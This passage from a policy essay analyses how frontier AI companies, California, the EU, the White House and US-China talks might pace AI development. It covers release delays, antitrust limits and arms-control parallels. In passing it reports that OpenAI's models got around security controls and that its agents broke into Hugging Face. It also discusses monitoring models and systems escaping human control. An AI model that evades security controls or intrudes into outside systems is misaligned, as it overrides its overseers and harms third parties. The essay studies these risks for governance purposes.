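That condition can require OpenAI to wait even when its safeguards are better than its rival's. Suppose the rival's model blocks half of all serious attempts at misuse, and OpenAI's unfinished safeguards would block 60%. If the two models' failures are statistically independent, people who try both succeed 70% of the time, compared with 50% when only the rival's model was available. OpenAI's release would add to the danger, so it should wait the full three months. If the rival blocks nothing, attackers already succeed every time and OpenAI's release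 adds almost no risk of this kind, so this clause, too, is most permissive when the rival's safeguards are weakest.

Google would have to judge whether releasing without the safeguard left an acceptable risk, and could keep using the model internally in the meantime. Meta would hold back a model that gave significant help to an attacker, but the rival's release would make it easier to argue that the model wasn't uniquely dangerous. SpaceXAI would wait if the missing safeguard meant the model failed its two numerical tests, but those tests wouldn't stop a release if the danger lay elsewhere, such as in the model's hacking ability.

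All five companies could instead rewrite their frameworks during the week. Anthropic's board would have to approve the change in consultation with the trust, and the company would have to publish the new version by the day it took effect. The change might embarrass the company, but it wouldn't take three months.

### What California and the European Union add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It must not make materially false statements about its compliance. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

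SB 53 doesn't forbid a company from weakening its framework because of competition, but the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. In the hypothetical case, it could therefore change its framework this week, release the model next week and explain the change later. If it ignored its framework instead, the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation, far less than the $300 million the delay would cost, though the bad publicity might hurt the company more than the fine.

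The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, SpaceXAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories define in advance which risks they will accept, and agree not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. They must also send their safety frameworks, and any updates, to the EU's AI Office.

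The Code doesn't ban weaker rules either, but a company would have more trouble using a rival as an excuse. The AI Act requires the company to assess and reduce the serious risks of its own model, and the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or five times the cost of the delay. Rivals can still affect a company's security duties, because a signatory doesn't have to meet the Code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but a single open release can exempt every less capable model from those requirements.

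Companies can also keep their legal documents separate from their more ambitious promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. Mowshowitz complains that this amounts to one submission for the law and another "for real". The separation is defensible, because a company might promise less in its voluntary policy if every sentence could lead to a fine. But if the law covers only the compliance document, Anthropic could break the delay rules in Appendix A without breaking SB 53.

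## Limits agreed between companies and between governments

A developer that delays a release by three months to add a safeguard loses $300 million if its customers go to a rival. If the rival has to wait too, most customers will keep paying for the models they already use, and each company might lose only $50 million. A joint delay also removes more of the danger. With a replacement effect of 90%, a developer that waits alone removes only a tenth of the danger, because rivals supply the rest. If nobody releases a model without the safeguard, all of the danger is removed while the delay lasts. In this example, a joint delay costs each company a sixth as much as a lone one and removes ten times as much danger, so it achieves 60 times as much per dollar.

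Developers that fear a catastrophe therefore have good reason to want limits that bind everyone. If the same limits apply to all rivals, none of them falls behind the others, and security conflicts much less with commerce. But a joint delay still postpones whatever good the new models would do, and companies outside the agreement can use the time to catch up. Rivals that agree to hold back a better product are also acting like a cartel, so customers may doubt their motives.

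### Amodei's plan for pacing

In September, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

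He says the steps don't have to happen strictly in this order, but the evaluators matter for the other two steps, because a company won't slow down for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions METR's independence, reporting that some of its money comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and its finding that AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress was not favourable to the company.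 Accenture, a consulting firm Anthropic also hired as an evaluator, has a more obvious conflict of interest because Anthropic is paying it $1 billion over five years, according to the same article. Anthropic could decline to renew a contract after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor for one.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act by themselves, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. He believes an extra year or two now, before AI reaches critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk. A year is nearly nine times as long as the delay Anthropic has imposed on itself.

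Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed pacing within days. Later in September, Altman told the UN Security Council that developers shouldn't train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control. But endorsing a limit demands little of a company until the limit takes effect. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing more advanced models after their leaders called for a slowdown.

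Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown because he thinks each company can delay its own products without waiting for the others. Trump opposed it because of China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Altman responded by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

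Other critics accept that competition is dangerous but don't want the companies winning it to manage it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is winning it and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei largely concedes this. He wrote in September that regulation is the most effective way to pace AI because it also covers companies that won't cooperate, and in November that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

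### Five principles for a law

Amodei had already asked in June for outside testing of powerful models and for government power to block their release. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarizes that proposal. The principles he published on November 30 would also let the authorities stop a company from training a model or using it internally. This addition is important because the worst incidents of the summer began inside OpenAI before any release. The table compares each principle with Anthropic's own practice, drawing on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

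| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments when training starts, when internal use starts and at release, plus disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes a risk report every three to six months |
| Testing and auditing | Checks by a government agency or an approved third party, with a power to block release, training or internal use | Lets METR assess its models, but METR can't block them |
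| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's | Has let evaluators in, with less than full access |
| Waiting period | About 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve the next generation, which a regulator could extend | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Standards that rise with capability | A power to stop training or deployment if safety and security don't match the model's abilities | Has moved its next pretraining run from November to January, or later if its safeguards aren't ready |

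Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access. The Straits Times reports that the company used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

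The waiting period is the most original of the five ideas. It is meant to prevent each new model from immediately helping to build a better one. A 90-day wait would lengthen the time between generations by about half if each took six months to build, but would quadruple it if each took one month. The rule therefore has most effect when AI is improving itself fastest. However fast models could train their successors, a 90-day wait would allow only four generations a year, compared with 26 under Anthropic's 14-day wait.

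Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing down to 50. He now thinks that 85 would have been more accurate and that the driver should stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the decisive level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, while six waits of the length Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months.

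Häggström is right that 84 days is very little time to solve alignment. The rule is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model for research during the wait. But Anthropic is willing to wait 60 to 90 days instead of 14 if the law imposes the same wait on everyone else, which is some of the best evidence of how much agreement matters to a developer.

Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the rules. This is a clear improvement on the draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October, which would have overridden important state laws. Mowshowitz supports both positions but worries about enforcement. He doesn't see how a law could specify a risk report that a company such as Meta or SpaceXAI couldn't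 easily game.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed two principles for shared standards. The first is a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were so far ahead that people couldn't understand what it was doing. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second principle is that a company must show that its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability.

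The second principle is close to Amodei's fifth, but the limit on superintelligence is different from anything in his list. His waiting period would restrict how fast AI improves without capping how capable it can become. OpenAI's limit would set such a cap, but a company could approach it as quickly as it liked.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower scores are better. One advantage is that a company can't easily explain away a number. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that models divide text differently.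 Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150 shorter ones that are easier to guess. If the first model's perplexity is 8, the second's is 4.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. This is a serious gap, because a developer could make a model much more capable without changing its score. OpenAI would therefore combine perplexity with other tests. It would focus the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, which it says becomes harder as models improve. This is sensible, since people need to notice a problem before they can correct it.

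InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. It also says the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. OpenAI had been more specific about law in September, when it asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, one rule would require written notice when a model gets around security controls, as OpenAI's own models had just done.

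OpenAI cites its September halt as an example of why companies need shared standards. It stopped training its best models without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards. Yet the day after the halt began, OpenAI said in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* that it was building an automated AI researcher and using it to work on alignment. Amodei's waiting period would slow down this kind of system, so the two companies may have more trouble agreeing on a specific limit than on the need for one.

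### The White House accord

The only document that all the big American developers have signed doesn't slow anyone down. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls:

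- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord probably requires the most change from Meta and SpaceXAI, whose published frameworks had called for much less outside review. But the auditor only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. A company with weak rules could therefore pass the audit by following them.

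The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might later make sense to turn the four layers into law, but for now nobody can enforce them. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who had objected to an industry-wide slowdown, could sign alongside Amodei because the accord doesn't include one.

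### Antitrust law and the charge of a cartel

Amodei writes that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" without government support. The main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement. Courts usually condemn a plain agreement to limit output without asking whether it did any good. A safety motive may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it feared low bids would lead to dangerous work. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the engineers couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition was harmful.

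OpenAI and Anthropic can probably share alignment research, tell each other about incidents and write technical standards. They would run a much greater legal risk if they agreed that neither would train a larger model before March. But American law generally lets competitors lobby together for a statute that slows them all down, which gives developers another reason to prefer legislation to a private deal.

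Congress could also give AI companies an exemption from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one a "ruse". An earlier case gives some grounds for suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled without admitting it. Like the AI companies, they had a common interest in slowing a technology down, but in their case the technology made their products safer. A reasonable exemption for AI would cover only agreements to delay dangerous capabilities, require government officials to attend the talks, and expire after a year or two.

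The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel that protects Anthropic, because only rich, established companies could afford to comply. The concern about fixed costs is fair. Anthropic's contract with Accenture averages $200 million a year, which would be a fifth of revenue for a start-up that takes in $1 billion. A smaller company would need less evaluation but would still spend a larger share of its revenue on it.

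However, Amodei's principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and the waiting period would hurt the leaders most, because a company six months behind could use the pause to catch up. It would be easier to believe that Amodei wanted to entrench Anthropic if he had asked only for audits and paperwork.

### Beijing's response and the September summit

Amodei's third step depends on China, whose state media reacted angrily. Alberto quotes the Global Times, which wrote that the proposal aimed to preserve American dominance through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global AI governance. The reaction isn't surprising, because a plan that preserves both the American lead and the export controls could look to a Chinese official like a request to accept second place.

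The US and Chinese governments nevertheless discussed AI during trade consultations. On September 21, nine days after Amodei published his essay, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Xi Jinping then visited Washington. By September 26, the two sides had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that they did not reach a formal agreement on AI.

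Trump made clear that he had not agreed to slow down, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above most independent estimates, and gave it as a reason for sharing less: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who warns that it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. The investor Stephen Wu adds that a hotline's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers. If the theft of a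 model's weights counts, for instance, a government might be reporting the theft to the government that committed it.

The November talks have produced few public results so far. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that around November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had established the dialogue and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which is a general promise about the relationship. Neither government is known to have published a definition of an AI incident or any limit on AI development.

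### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Smaller groups of countries have gone ahead without the United States and China. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to accept outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the document sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Google and Meta, which had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, didn't sign the Paris Call, so they made no promises under it to other countries where their models could do harm.

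On November 23 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN would give a say to the many countries that have no frontier developer but would suffer in a catastrophe. It could hardly force the two leading countries to comply, because each can veto any binding Security Council resolution. Like the hotline, Guterres's request therefore depends on those two governments.

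### Tightening controls while negotiating

Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz reports that the November essay supports three bills on chip controls. The case for doing both is that a lead gives the United States leverage, as Anthropic argues in its *2028* paper. China would have a reason to accept limits if it expected to lose an unrestricted race, and a government that felt secure in its lead could risk offering some.

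Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI gives him more leeway to approve talks. But Trump has also used the lead as a reason not to open up to China, so his confidence may also limit what talks can achieve. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The objection is that controls signal bad faith. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If Beijing believes Washington will try to hold China back no matter what, it gains nothing by cooperating. It may also suspect that the real purpose of a safety inspection is to find better targets for the next round of controls.

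Events since September show that controls don't prevent talks altogether. On September 8, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of mass distillation, and China threatened countermeasures the next day. Within three weeks the two governments had agreed to set up the incident channel. The new American rule on renting advanced chips took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and they still agreed to draw up an action plan. But China gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline. Its resentment of the controls might matter far more if a limit on large data centres required it to give up a chance of catching up.

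### What the Cold War suggests

For four decades, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union through a committee known as CoCom, and they signed several arms agreements with Moscow during that time. A state can therefore combine technology controls with arms control, though it is less clear whether the export restrictions helped.

A large lead did not guarantee an agreement in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. Stalin might have refused any offer, but the plan would have required the weaker side to accept inspections first and trust the stronger side to disarm afterwards. A proposal that China accept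 limits while American chip controls stay in place would have a similar weakness.

Bargaining from strength worked better in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which produced two agreements in 1972. Soviet leaders worried about American missile defences, and President Richard Nixon was willing to limit them in return for a freeze on the number of missile launchers. The historian John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that Nixon's officials also used the talks to compete, seeking to restrain the growth of the Soviet arsenal while leaving the United States free to exploit its better technology.

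The agreements did not limit missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, because the United States wanted to protect its lead in them. It began deploying these missiles in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed about five years later. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so the United States lost its lead, and by the end of the decade many Americans feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy their land-based missiles. An AI agreement that exempted the most capable models because America was ahead would repeat this mistake, and would leave out the systems most likely to escape control.

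In 1983 the United States began stationing new missiles in Western Europe after failing to negotiate the removal of similar Soviet ones. Soviet negotiators walked out, and more than a year of dangerous tension passed before talks resumed. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all missiles of that class. Supporters of such pressure can cite the treaty, while critics can cite the walkout and the arrival of a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was much more willing to compromise. A similar break in talks about AI could do far more harm, because models might advance by several generations before the negotiators returned.

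In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that many arms agreements fail because the monitoring needed to catch cheating would also expose secrets that an enemy could use in an attack. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from space, without entering a base. Large data centres are the closest equivalent to those silos in AI, which is a further reason to begin with them.

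Nixon gained leverage from missile defence because he was prepared to give it up. Amodei wants to keep chip controls in place throughout the negotiations, and he hasn't said which Chinese concession would justify relaxing them. The United States could test whether its lead gives it leverage by making a specific offer. For example, it could offer licences for a fixed number of chips, in data centres open to American inspectors, in return for a Chinese cap on the largest training runs.
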